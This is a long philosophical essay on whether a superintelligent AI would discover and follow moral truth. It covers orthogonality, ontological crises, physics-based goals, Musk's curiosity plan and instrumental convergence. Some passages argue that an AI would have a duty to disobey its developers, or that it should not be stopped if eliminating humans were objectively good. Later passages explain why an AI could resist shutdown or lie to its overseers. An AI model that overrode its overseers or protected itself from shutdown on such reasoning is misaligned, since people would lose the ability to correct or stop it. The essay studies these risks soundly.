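One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay responded by comparing moral beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. A thinker reasons from wherever it starts towards the nearest centre. Only one centre is true, but it looks no different from the others. Greater intelligence would then bring the thinker to a centre sooner, but not necessarily to the right one. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning can give us new insights as well as make our existing beliefs more consistent. Much of the dispute about whether a superintelligence would find moral truths depends on which of them is right.

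*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street's argument, which is that it would apply equally to our reasons for believing things, since evolution also influenced what we count as good evidence. It seems absurd to conclude that the evidence for a round Earth depends on our attitudes, so perhaps we shouldn't draw that conclusion about reasons for action either. But developers would have a way to correct a system that ignored good evidence, because it would make false predictions and fail at its tasks, while a system that ignored moral truths might succeed at every task.

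Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain claim about value is true, and the other side if it is false. For example, if pain is usually bad, then evolution, which made us hate pain, happened to lead us to the truth. If pain isn't usually bad, we were badly misled, but that would be a fact about us and no objection to realism. This argument may well save realism, but an AI couldn't use it to work out whether the claim is true, so it gives us little reason to be confident that the AI would find the truth.

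### Knowing what is right and not caring

The philosopher David Brink raises an objection to the third premise by asking us to consider an amoralist, a person who knows what is right and has no motivation to do it. He might write excellent papers on ethics and give his friends good moral advice, then steal from them without any reluctance. If such a person is possible, someone can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* notes that amoralists appear to include people who are rational and strong-willed, as well as people who are ill or confused.

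Some medical evidence also bears on whether moral understanding motivates people. Injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, can leave people able to answer moral questions sensibly but apparently unmoved by their answers. The Routledge Encyclopedia describes how the philosopher Adina Roskies used these patients, and the case of Phineas Gage, to argue against strong internalism. Such cases are rare, and they are open to interpretation because a patient may only be repeating moral views formed before the injury.

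Internalists usually answer in one of two ways. Some deny that the amoralist really judges anything to be right. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that when an amoralist calls an act "right", he means only that other people call it right. Others limit internalism to people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or fully rational. This allows for a severely depressed person who knows she ought to help a friend but can't bring herself to care.

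Dung argues that neither answer makes a superintelligence safe. Suppose an AI declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. If Hare is right, the AI never made a genuine moral judgment, but that doesn't prevent the deaths. If internalism covers only psychologically normal or fully rational agents, it applies to the AI only if someone can show that the AI is one of them.

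The argument therefore has a doubtful premise whichever way we read "accepts". If accepting a moral truth requires being motivated by it, the third premise is true by definition, but the second is doubtful, because an AI could answer every moral question correctly without being motivated by any of the answers. If accepting a moral truth only requires knowing it, a capable AI probably would accept it, but the amoralist shows that the AI might still not be motivated by it.

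Bostrom avoids the dispute about internalism. He says that even if there were moral facts that moved anyone who fully understood them, an agent could be perfect at choosing means to its ends but lack the ability to understand those facts fully. Such an agent would act without making moral judgments, as a chess program already does on a small scale when it chooses excellent moves without judging whether winning is good. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a very general intelligence is unlikely to lack the ability to understand moral facts, because choosing means is only one part of a general ability to reason. He might be right about how such systems usually develop, but Bostrom's argument only requires that an agent without this ability be possible.

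Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters morally may depend on the same abilities as learning about the rest of the world. He cites evidence that psychopaths have problems with some kinds of learning. If he is right, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sense without damaging its intelligence. Dung answers that this concerns the ability to *recognize* what is right, and an AI could have that ability without wanting to use it for anything except making paperclips. His answer works if Railton's evidence is only about recognition, but it would fail if systems also needed some concern for others to learn well. Dung accepts that the orthogonality thesis would be in doubt if certain abilities required certain goals.

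### Pain on a future Tuesday

Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, though once Tuesday comes he cares about his pain in the normal way. The case is a useful test because the man makes none of the ordinary mistakes. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt much more than one on Wednesday, that he will be the one who suffers, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar.

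Most people at first think he is irrational, and there is a practical reason to agree. Suppose he has booked a mild operation for Wednesday, and the clinic charges $50 to change a booking. On Monday he pays to replace it with an agonizing operation on Tuesday. As that operation begins, he starts to care about the pain and pays another $50 to go back to Wednesday. He has lost $100 and has the same booking he started with. Still, he is efficient at getting what he wants at each moment, and if he foresaw the problem, he could insist on a no-refund booking.

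Imagine hospital software that schedules operations to minimize patients' total pain but ignores all pain on Tuesdays. It therefore puts the most painful procedures on Tuesdays and never classifies this as a mistake afterward. It predicts perfectly how much each patient will suffer. More physics or physiology would not change its schedule, because it already has all the relevant facts.

Parfit would have had an argument for calling this software irrational. If rationality required only knowing the facts and following one's preferences consistently, the software would be rational. Its schedule is obviously unreasonable, so rationality must require more than that. But this argument gives no reason to expect intelligence to solve the problem. If the software is making a mistake, then a system can know all the facts of nature, reason well from them, and still make that mistake.

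Bentham's Bulldog draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a far more intelligent version of the man would realize that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and that an intelligent enough AI would similarly realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Even if he is right about the man, the comparison with paperclips is weak. The man already cares about pain on six days of the week, so he only has to drop an arbitrary exception. The equivalent AI would be a paperclip maximizer that ignored paperclips made on Tuesdays, and dropping that exception would lead it to make more paperclips.

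Whether the man is irrational or only unusual depends on what we mean by "irrational". To predict what an AI will do, we need to know whether becoming more capable would make it change such a preference. The example gives us no reason to think so unless we already believe that intelligence includes sensitivity to what is worth wanting. Bentham's Bulldog is himself far from certain, putting the probability of moral realism at about 85% but giving the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds. If the thesis could be false only if realism is true, he must give the rest of his argument about a 59% chance of working (0.5 ÷ 0.85).

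### Does education improve people's goals?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Aaronson offers evidence from history instead of metaethics. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 can care mainly about heroin, but he thinks it would usually take some effort to separate intelligence from good goals that far. Instead of the orthogonality thesis, he proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in which the angle between intelligence and goals is a bit less than 90 degrees. He doesn't say how much less. In statistics, the correlation between two quantities is the cosine of the angle between them, so an angle of 80 degrees, for example, would mean a weak correlation of about 0.17.

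His main evidence is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening our empathy and helping to end slavery. He also calls the Second World War a huge test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted better scientists. He admits exceptions, such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who worked for Germany.

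The point about education is stronger than the one about the Allied victory. The Allies also had more factories and soldiers, and they included Stalin's Soviet Union, so their victory is weak evidence about whether intelligence and morality go together. But even the effect of education may depend on what people are like before they go to school. Children usually have some concern for others already, and learning about slavery gives them something new to be concerned about. An AI without such concern might learn the same history and not be moved by it. An AI trained on human writing may be somewhere in between.

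By 2025 Aaronson was less confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that he didn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in a way that will matter in practice. In the comments, he was still skeptical of strong forms of the orthogonality thesis.

Intelligence may lead to good behavior without requiring moral truths. Sekatskaya suggests that any intelligent social beings will tend to adopt certain norms, such as not killing members of their own group, because groups without these norms die out. But an AI that didn't depend on a group would not face this pressure. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three possible routes to good behavior: treating people well might serve an AI's other goals, the AI might keep a benevolent disposition as it grew more intelligent, or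 it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged these routes insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately designed the AI for them.

### Would a moral AI do what people want?

Even if the argument works, and a superintelligent AI discovers the moral truth and acts on it, people might not like the results. If it concluded that a pig's suffering matters as much as a person's, it might close every factory farm in the world, even though most people eat meat. That could be a disaster or a great moral advance, depending on whether the AI was right, and we would have no easy way to check.

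Sekatskaya accepts the consequence that an AI would have a duty to disobey its developers if it found that the values they had given it conflicted with the objective moral truth. She expects one such conflict because developers treat AI systems as tools, a status that an AI would reject if it saw itself as a moral agent.

She also says that recognizing an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it. People break moral laws all the time, and we can blame them only because they could have done otherwise. This seems right, but it conflicts with her claim that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the objective moral truth. If such an AI is free to do wrong, as she says moral agents are, knowing the moral truth doesn't guarantee that it will follow it.

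If there are moral truths that move AIs, they might not make AIs friendly, so we can't ignore the possibility that such truths exist. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) calls the assumption that these AIs would be friendly "illicitly anthropocentric". Superintelligences might come to understand the universe better than we do, discover some purpose in it, and find that humans play no part in that purpose. The essay also describes a risk in trying to make an AI friendly. To look after us reliably, an AI would have to understand what it is like to have goals and relationships that can go well or badly. That would make it a rational agent, and if Kant was right, rational agents will end up with the same values, whatever we wanted them to have. An AI designed to care for us might therefore set us aside, which a simpler machine would not do.

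Bentham's Bulldog is less worried. He argues that an AI that has discovered the correct morality will get rid of us only if that is objectively good, in which case we shouldn't try to prevent it. Dung makes a similar remark about human extinction in a footnote. The reasoning is consistent, but few people would find it reassuring, and it applies only to an AI that has found the moral truth. An AI that was equally determined to do right but mistaken about ethics could do the same things, and it might be just as sure of itself.

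In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Price and Vold write that for safety's sake we want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", and they ask whether AI would then have to police human values. An ethically superhuman machine would hold standards that most of us don't live up to, and people who wanted it to be good might still object when it applied those standards to them.

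## How better physics can unsettle a goal or suggest one

Learning physics could change an AI's goal even if there are no moral truths to discover. A goal has to be about something, and a better theory may leave that thing out. Some people hope to find a goal in a physical quantity such as entropy. Others, including Elon Musk, would make understanding the universe the goal.

### A goal about something that doesn't exist

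The physicist Max Tegmark thinks that any goal we give an AI could lose its meaning as the AI learns more. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he imagines a machine programmed to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it comes to understand human consciousness completely and scientifically, and finds that there are no souls. Tegmark suggests that a goal like making human life as meaningful as possible might turn out to be undefined in the same way.

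If saving souls had been an instrumental goal, the machine could look for another way to achieve the goal it served. But saving souls was its final goal, so it has no further goal to guide it. Every plan now saves zero souls and has the same expected utility. Comparing expected utilities therefore can't settle whether the machine shuts down, keeps filling churches or does something else, so its behavior would depend on details such as how its programmers made it break ties.

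This happens only when nothing in the machine's new model counts as a saved soul. Doubting that souls exist would not be enough. If the machine still gave souls a one-in-a-billion chance of existing, each plan's expected number of saved souls would be a billion times smaller, but the plans would stay in the same order and churchgoing would still rank first.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world, and the crisis comes when the agent's goal refers to an ontology it has replaced. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, because they aren't fundamental or even clearly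 defined objects there.

Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc objects that such an agent, like AIXI, might tamper with its sensors. He prefers to state the goal in a model that the programmers understand and then translate it into whatever model the agent adopts later.

### Translating a goal into a new model

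De Blanc's method matches each state in the new model to states in the old one. The match can be uncertain, so it consists of probabilities. The value of a new state is then

**new value = Σ P(old state | new state) × old value**

For example, suppose one old state is worth 1 and every other old state is worth 0. If three new states match the state worth 1 with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, those probabilities become their values. The agent will aim for the new state worth 0.8. If it can't be certain of reaching that state, it will choose the one worth 0.5 over an even gamble between the other two, which is worth 0.45. But if all three match equally well, they have the same value, and the agent can no longer use the goal to rank them.

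De Blanc finds the probabilities by comparing how the two models behave. In a good match, we can translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict what an action will do, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. This must also work in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will register should agree. A computer program adjusts the match to make the total disagreement as small as it can.

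De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right end therefore kept its value of 1, and the other squares were worth 0. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the new second square would have been worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

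This agrees with what most people would expect, but the case is easy because the ends of the corridor look different from the middle. De Blanc mentions another possible reading, in which the agent should stop one square short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought. We can't determine which reading is correct from the corridor's true length. His method favors the first reading only because he chose to match states that behave alike. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

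Souls would be harder to translate. No sensor has ever detected one, so observations don't help much in choosing a match in the new model. The old model linked churchgoing to salvation, so the method might transfer the value to compassionate people who go to church. Or it might match saved souls equally well to every state, leaving the machine with no preferences. Neither result is probably what a theologian would mean by saving souls.

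### Why people still want warm houses

Many 18th-century scientists thought heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, that flowed from hot things to cold ones. By the late 19th century, physicists instead explained heat as the motion of particles. People still wanted warm houses, and their stoves worked as before. They could recognize warmth by touch or with a thermometer, whichever explanation was correct.

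The same reply works for de Blanc's temperature example. A quantum description of the air in a room still gives it a temperature, and the thermometer still reads 20 degrees. If engineers tell an AI to keep the room at 20 degrees, that goal can survive a change in the theory of atoms, whereas a goal of keeping a certain amount of caloric in the room may not.

Most of what people care about is more like warmth, which we can feel, than like caloric, the fluid once used to explain it. We want to stay alive, avoid pain and see our friends. A new theory of quantum gravity might describe all of this differently, but it would have to be consistent with the fact that people eat, get hurt and have friends. It could rule out souls, though, because nobody has observed one.

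Some everyday terms survive only approximately. Imagine a mission controller who wants two probes, one near the Earth and one near Mars, to fire their engines at the same moment. According to special relativity, observers who are moving relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same time. At speeds far below that of light, they disagree by about

**time difference ≈ relative speed × distance / (speed of light)²**

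If the probes are 225 million kilometres apart and the observers are moving relative to each other at 30 kilometres a second along the line between the probes, the difference is about 0.075 seconds. This makes no practical difference if the controller needs the engines to fire within a second of each other. If she needs them to fire within a millisecond, she has to specify whose clock she means, and relativity gives her no reason to choose one over another.

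The word "person" could cause more serious trouble. If a mind could be copied, an AI with the goal of keeping someone alive would have to decide whether a copy counted as that person. It might know every physical fact about the original and the copy and still not know which answer its programmers wanted.

How much an agent loses in such a crisis also depends on how many goals it has. Heylighen argues that evolved agents have no single utility function, because the preferences that helped their ancestors survive are spread throughout the body and brain. Someone who stops believing in heaven usually still loves their children and enjoys their dinner. Tegmark's machine is an extreme case because it has only one goal. An AI that learned many values from human texts would probably be more like the person who lost their faith, although it could still lose a value its designers thought important.

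### Genes and contraceptives

Tegmark also thinks that an AI could reject a goal that still made perfect sense. As it learned about the world, it would probably study itself and come to understand why it had its goal. He compares this to people learning about evolution. In his account, our genes optimized us for the single goal of passing them on, and once we understood this, we began to use contraceptives to defeat that goal. An AI might find the goal of protecting human values just as banal and look for loopholes in its programming.

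However, people used contraceptives long before Darwin, so they didn't need to understand evolution to defeat its "goal". Tegmark's own explanation also weakens the comparison. Evolution could not give us brains that calculate how many descendants each action would produce, so it gave us rough shortcuts, such as a desire for sex and a taste for sweet food. We pursue those desires rather than the reproduction they once led to. Most people therefore never had reproductive fitness as a final goal, so they could not have dropped it after learning some biology.

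The comparison is better evidence that training an AI to protect human values might produce an AI that wants something else, just as evolution selected for fitness and produced animals that wanted other things. Such an AI could find human values banal, but only because it had different preferences from the start. An AI whose only final goal was to protect human values would, like Häggström's paperclip maximizer, judge any change to that goal by the goal itself, and so would have a reason to keep it.

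Tegmark adds that children often give up their goals as they grow up and become more intelligent. They do, but growing up also changes their bodies and the people they spend time with, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in their goals comes from understanding more.

### Quantities that physics can define

Stating the goal in the language of physics from the start might avoid ontological crises, but Tegmark points out that a fully defined goal for the whole future would have to specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. Physics may not include a well-defined end of time, and if the particles reached the right arrangement earlier, they wouldn't usually stay in it. There are also more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) possible arrangements. Most contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody has any experience to help them judge how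 good such a universe would be.

Tegmark lists some simpler quantities that physicists could probably define exactly and that an AI could try to maximize. In each case, it is easy to think of a high-scoring universe that few people would want:

| Quantity | A universe that might score highly |
|---|---|
| Share of all matter that forms a given organism, such as humans | As much matter as possible turned into human bodies, however they live |
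| Causal entropy, a measure of future opportunities | An AI with many options and people with few |
| The AI's ability to predict the future | Surroundings so simple that nothing surprising happens |
| The universe's capacity for computation | Planets and their inhabitants turned into computers |
| The amount of consciousness | Vast numbers of conscious beings in pain |

Tegmark can't see why any one of these would naturally stand out as the right goal. He thinks consciousness might be an exception, because a universe without it would have no meaning on most reasonable definitions of "meaning". But he doubts we should simply maximize it, since ten billion people in unbearable pain would then count as better than nine billion happy ones.

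He concludes that the only goals we can program today that are guaranteed to stay well defined are about purely physical quantities, such as energy, entropy and particle arrangements. That guarantee seems too strong. Particles are not fundamental in modern quantum field theory, and general relativity has no generally accepted definition of the total energy of an expanding universe. Future physicists might abandon some of today's technical terms, as earlier ones abandoned caloric. A goal about healthy children could outlast a goal about particles, even though nobody can define "healthy" exactly.

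Tegmark also warns that a superintelligent AI with a rigorously defined goal would probably achieve it better by eliminating us, because humans aren't the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem. This is plausible for an AI that maximizes computation without limit, but it doesn't apply to every goal. A goal stated in everyday terms can refer to people directly, and it may still make sense when the AI's understanding of physics changes.

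### Entropy and the second law

Entropy is the most popular candidate for a goal that physics could supply. It measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of particles would look the same from the outside. The second law of thermodynamics implies that the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls, so increasing entropy can seem to be the universe's goal.

A refrigerator shows why the second law of thermodynamics can't settle what anyone should do. When heat flows into or out of something at a steady temperature, its entropy changes by the amount of heat divided by the temperature in kelvins. If a refrigerator takes 1,000 joules of heat from food at 275 K, the food's entropy falls by 3.64 joules per kelvin. If the motor uses 300 joules of electricity, the refrigerator releases 1,300 joules into a kitchen at 295 K, and the kitchen's entropy rises by 4.41 joules per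 kelvin, so total entropy rises by 0.77. Total entropy also rises if someone unplugs the refrigerator and the food warms up and rots, so the second law gives us no reason to choose between keeping the food and letting it spoil.

Some acts raise entropy faster than others, so an agent with the goal of raising entropy as fast as possible would rather burn a house down than run a refrigerator. But that preference would come from the goal someone had given the agent. The second law only rules out a fall in total entropy, so a slow rise satisfies it as well as a fast one.

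Few people would want that goal if they thought about what it leads to. Tegmark notes that, ignoring gravity, maximum entropy means heat death, a state in which everything is uniform and nothing changes.

### Keeping options open

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a more attractive quantity, causal entropy. It concerns the paths a system could follow over some future period, whereas ordinary entropy concerns the arrangements the system could be in now. They argued that moving towards states with more possible futures is a hallmark of intelligence. In one of their simulations, a cart balanced a pole upright without being given that task. An upright pole can fall or swing in many ways, so more futures are open to it.

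Suppose an agent in de Blanc's five-square corridor has to move to a neighboring square at each step. Over the next two steps, it could take two paths from either end, three from the squares next to the ends, and four from the middle. If every path counts equally, causal entropy is the logarithm of these numbers, so the agent will go to the middle. De Blanc's agent wanted to stand at the right-hand end, where it has the fewest paths.

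The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Over one step or three, the middle square ties with the squares on either side. Someone has to choose the number of steps, and physics gives no reason to choose two rather than three.

They also have to choose whose options count. A burglar with a master key has more possible futures than one without, but the people in the building may have fewer. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk recalled an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico where someone proposed that AI should maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, provided that people don't harm others. Many people would find this much more appealing than maximizing an AI's own options. Its appeal comes from the concern for people and the ban on harming them, neither of which comes from thermodynamics.

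### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as they can. One of its founders is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who at first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The founders appealed to the work of another physicist, Jeremy England, who had suggested that when an outside source of energy drives a group of atoms, they will often settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. The founders see life and civilization as results of this tendency, and think we should go along with it by building larger and more intelligent civilizations that capture more energy.

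England's idea applies to certain kinds of driven system and is not a law that all matter dissipates as much energy as possible. Even if it were, civilization would be a poor way to increase dissipation on Earth. The planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and sends nearly all of it back into space as low-temperature heat, which has far more entropy. Deserts do this as well as cities do. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or roughly one part in 6,000 of the sunlight absorbed. The Earth also reflects about 50,000 terawatts of sunlight, so darkening the planet to absorb more of it could increase entropy production much more than building data centers would.

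The appeal to physics also has a problem that better numbers wouldn't fix. If thermodynamics made the growth of civilization inevitable, that growth wouldn't need a movement to support it. If people can slow it, for example through a government ban on new data centers, then slowing it is as consistent with thermodynamics as speeding it up.

An accelerationist could answer that societies which use more energy tend to outcompete those which use less. That might be true, and it would give a government good reason to worry about falling behind. But it is a prediction about who will win, and wanting to win is a further preference (this is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" again). Accelerationists can also say that they simply value growth and intelligence, but then they are defending a value in the same way as everyone else.

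### An AI that wants to understand the universe

The other way to connect physics with a goal is to make understanding itself the final goal. Most people want knowledge mainly because it helps them get other things. The online essay *Maximal curiousity is not useful* contrasts this with a child who loves dinosaurs and learns about them for their own sake. A maximally curious AI would want to learn about everything the way that child learns about dinosaurs.

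Musk proposed such an AI in July 2023, when he introduced his company xAI. He thought it would be the safest kind to build because, as Fortune (2023) quotes him, "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity." He added that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

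He has kept the main idea since then. Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025) reports him saying that it is more interesting to see humanity continue than to exterminate it, and that an AI should also have some appreciation of beauty. He gave a fuller argument in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast:

1. Nobody can understand the universe without existing, so an AI that wants to understand it will want intelligence to survive and spread.
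2. A curious AI will want to know what becomes of humanity, along with everything else.
3. Getting rid of people would free only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose all the information it could have got from them.
4. The AI will therefore keep humanity going.

Musk doesn't claim this is certain to work. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that he doesn't expect humans to stay in control of something far more intelligent than they are.

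He has a good point that keeping people would take few resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected nearly all the rest could leave us our share and lose very little. But that is a reason to keep people only if the AI can't do anything more interesting with the same material.

Musk had said that people are more interesting than rocks, and Patel replied that the AI could turn the Earth into something more interesting than either. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot wouldn't be very interesting. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that the AI could make the robots different from one another. If the Earth had an interest score of 1 as bare rock, 100 with people on it and 1,000 with a million species of designed creatures, an AI that maximized interest would choose the creatures.

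### What it would do with people after studying them

Scott Alexander replied to Musk the same month in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argued that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well. A curious AI might decide that human suffering is more interesting than human happiness, or make half of us happy and use the other half as a control group. It could also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then study simulations, which might take fewer resources than keeping a real society.

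Even a happy society might not hold the AI's attention. Alexander writes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then went back to other experiments, including drowning rats to see how long they would struggle. He guesses that the AI would scan everyone, get rid of the originals, run its simulations, and finally take the Earth apart to build a huge particle accelerator.

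This prediction is deliberately extreme, but a simple calculation shows why curiosity about a subject tends to run out. If we flip a coin to learn how biased it is, we typically know its chance of heads to within about 5 percentage points after 100 flips, and to within half a point after 10,000. Another 100 flips would then add almost nothing to what we know. If an AI's final goal is to learn, and it already knows how people work, another century of watching them may do very little for that goal.

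Musk could reply that people, unlike coins, would always give the AI something new to see. Human history is full of chance events whose effects grow, so the AI could not simulate exactly how ours will turn out. That is probably true, but it is also true of the storms on Jupiter. An AI that cares about general principles may finish studying people quite soon, while one that cares about every unpredictable detail will never finish but has no special reason to study people rather than storms.

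Programmers would have to choose between definitions like these, and the obvious ones cause problems. If they reward an AI for being surprised, random noise becomes the most interesting thing to it, because nobody can predict noise. Alexander suggests that such an AI might eventually want to replace people with noise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues found a small version of this problem in 2018, when they put a television showing random images in a virtual maze. An agent rewarded for prediction errors was drawn to the television and took much longer to explore the maze. If programmers instead reward an AI for reducing its errors, it will get no reward from noise, but it will also stop getting any from people once it has learned what it can about them.

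Rewarding accuracy doesn't help either. Musk says that a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go, and TheZvi answers that humanity's future is easiest to predict if humanity is extinct. Alexander similarly argues that an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system could achieve this by emptying the solar system.

A curious AI might still keep some of us, since it could want at least a sample of everything. When Patel said that humans aren't helping chimpanzees to spread, Musk pointed out that we have created protected areas for them. According to Huxiu, he said in December 2026 that a superintelligence might regard our alliances and wars as we regard those of chimpanzee tribes, which we watch and take notes on. A reserve is better than extinction, but people mostly set up chimpanzee reserves because they cared about the animals. Curiosity alone would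 give an observer no reason to stop a war between chimpanzees.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more general reason for doubt. It argues that a superintelligence that valued truth above everything would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. This seems right for an AI that values only truth. It would not follow for one that also valued human welfare, but our protection would then come from its concern for welfare.

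### Does good physics require good values?

Musk also thinks that science will keep an AI honest. He told Patel that no one can discover new physics without seeking the truth, and that developers will increasingly train AI by testing its designs against reality, where a persuasive argument can't keep a flawed rocket from blowing up.

Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists were rigorous and made real discoveries, yet nobody concludes that they should have had more power. Musk replied that scientists who can't escape a system may work within it without believing in it, and gave the example of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer the objection. Von Braun's rockets worked, and Germany used them to attack London. An AI could likewise design a working engine and lie to its developers about the engine's purpose, and no test of the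 engine would reveal the lie.

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly this goal. Developers can reward it for acting curious, but many different goals would produce the same behavior in training. An AI that explores Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune might love discovery, or it might want a complete inventory of matter. Yudkowsky and Soares's website cites Grok as evidence of this difficulty. In 2025, after it was instructed not to avoid well-supported but politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This shows that xAI could not reliably control Grok's behavior, but it doesn't test what a truly curious AI would do.

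Alexander recommends building AI that follows orders first. If Musk told such an AI to be maximally curious and it began experimenting on people, he could tell it to stop. An AI that had curiosity as its final goal from the beginning would have no reason to obey him.

By December 2026 Musk was no longer relying on curiosity alone. He wants people to preserve the values of free action, free thought, free expression and reward for merit, and to "try to imbue AI with those values", as Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him. He calls them American values and says they are not shared worldwide. An AI with these values might well be safer for people than one that was only curious. But by choosing them, Musk has decided whose morality an AI should have, a question he hoped to avoid in 2023.

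## How understanding can lead to instrumental behaviour

An AI that valued free thought, an AI that was only curious and an AI that counted grains of sand would all need electricity. Very different goals can require the same means, but an agent has to know something about the world to identify them. Knowledge can therefore change what an agent does without changing its final goal.

Suppose a controller runs the pumps in a mine, and its only final goal is to keep the tunnels dry. Then it learns that an engineer sometimes switches it off, and that the tunnels flood when she does. This gives the controller a reason to prevent her from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

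### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any efficient goal-seeking system would show certain "basic drives". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four that recur in his theory: to become more efficient, to keep its goal from changing, to acquire resources and to stay in operation. Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so his theory allows that designers could prevent these drives.

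Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. People don't have an urge to fill out their tax returns. They do it because not doing it would cause trouble that got in the way of other things they want. His own list, which *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats, has five instrumental goals:

- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged
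- cognitive enhancement, which includes getting better at reasoning
- technological perfection, or finding better ways to turn resources into results
- resource acquisition

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that goals like these would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, and adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize that they would help it. So understanding could affect what an AI does across many different final goals.

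The strength of these reasons depends on the final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but points out that survival would then be useful only until the coffee arrives. *Institutional AI* gives the example of an agent that calculates digits of π and so has a reason to acquire unlimited resources. That is true if the agent always wants more digits. But a laptop can calculate the first million within seconds, so an agent that wants only those has no use for a data center.

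### When knowledge is worth paying for

An agent has two devices, and it knows that exactly one of them works. It gets a utility of 1 if it picks the working device and 0 otherwise. If it guesses, its expected utility is 0.5. It could instead run an experiment that costs 0.1 and shows for certain which device works. Its expected utility is then

**1 − 0.1 = 0.9**

The agent should run the experiment, and the calculation doesn't include the device's purpose, which could be to monitor a heart or to detonate explosives.

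Running the experiment is not always the best choice. If the agent is already 95% sure which device works, picking that one gives 0.95, while running the experiment first gives 0.9. If the experiment is unreliable and its result is right only 55% of the time, following it gives 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

An experiment that used no time or other resources could never make an agent worse off in expectation, because the agent could ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in the 1960s. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses Good's theorem to support the claim that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal. He notes that acquiring information almost always takes some resources, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

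So far the agent has learned which device works, but not why. Now suppose it faces a thousand such pairs. Guessing every time gives an expected total of 500, and testing every pair gives 900. If the agent could give up 20 once to discover the law that determines which devices work, it would get 980. An agent with many varied tasks can therefore have a reason to learn the laws of nature even if it has no curiosity. It would stop investigating once it expected further investigation to lower its total, whereas Musk's curious AI would want to know more for its own sake.

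### When an agent has a reason to protect its switch

A second agent has a task that takes ten days. It gets a utility of 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. Each day there is a 5% chance that someone shuts it down for good. The chance that it finishes is

**0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60**

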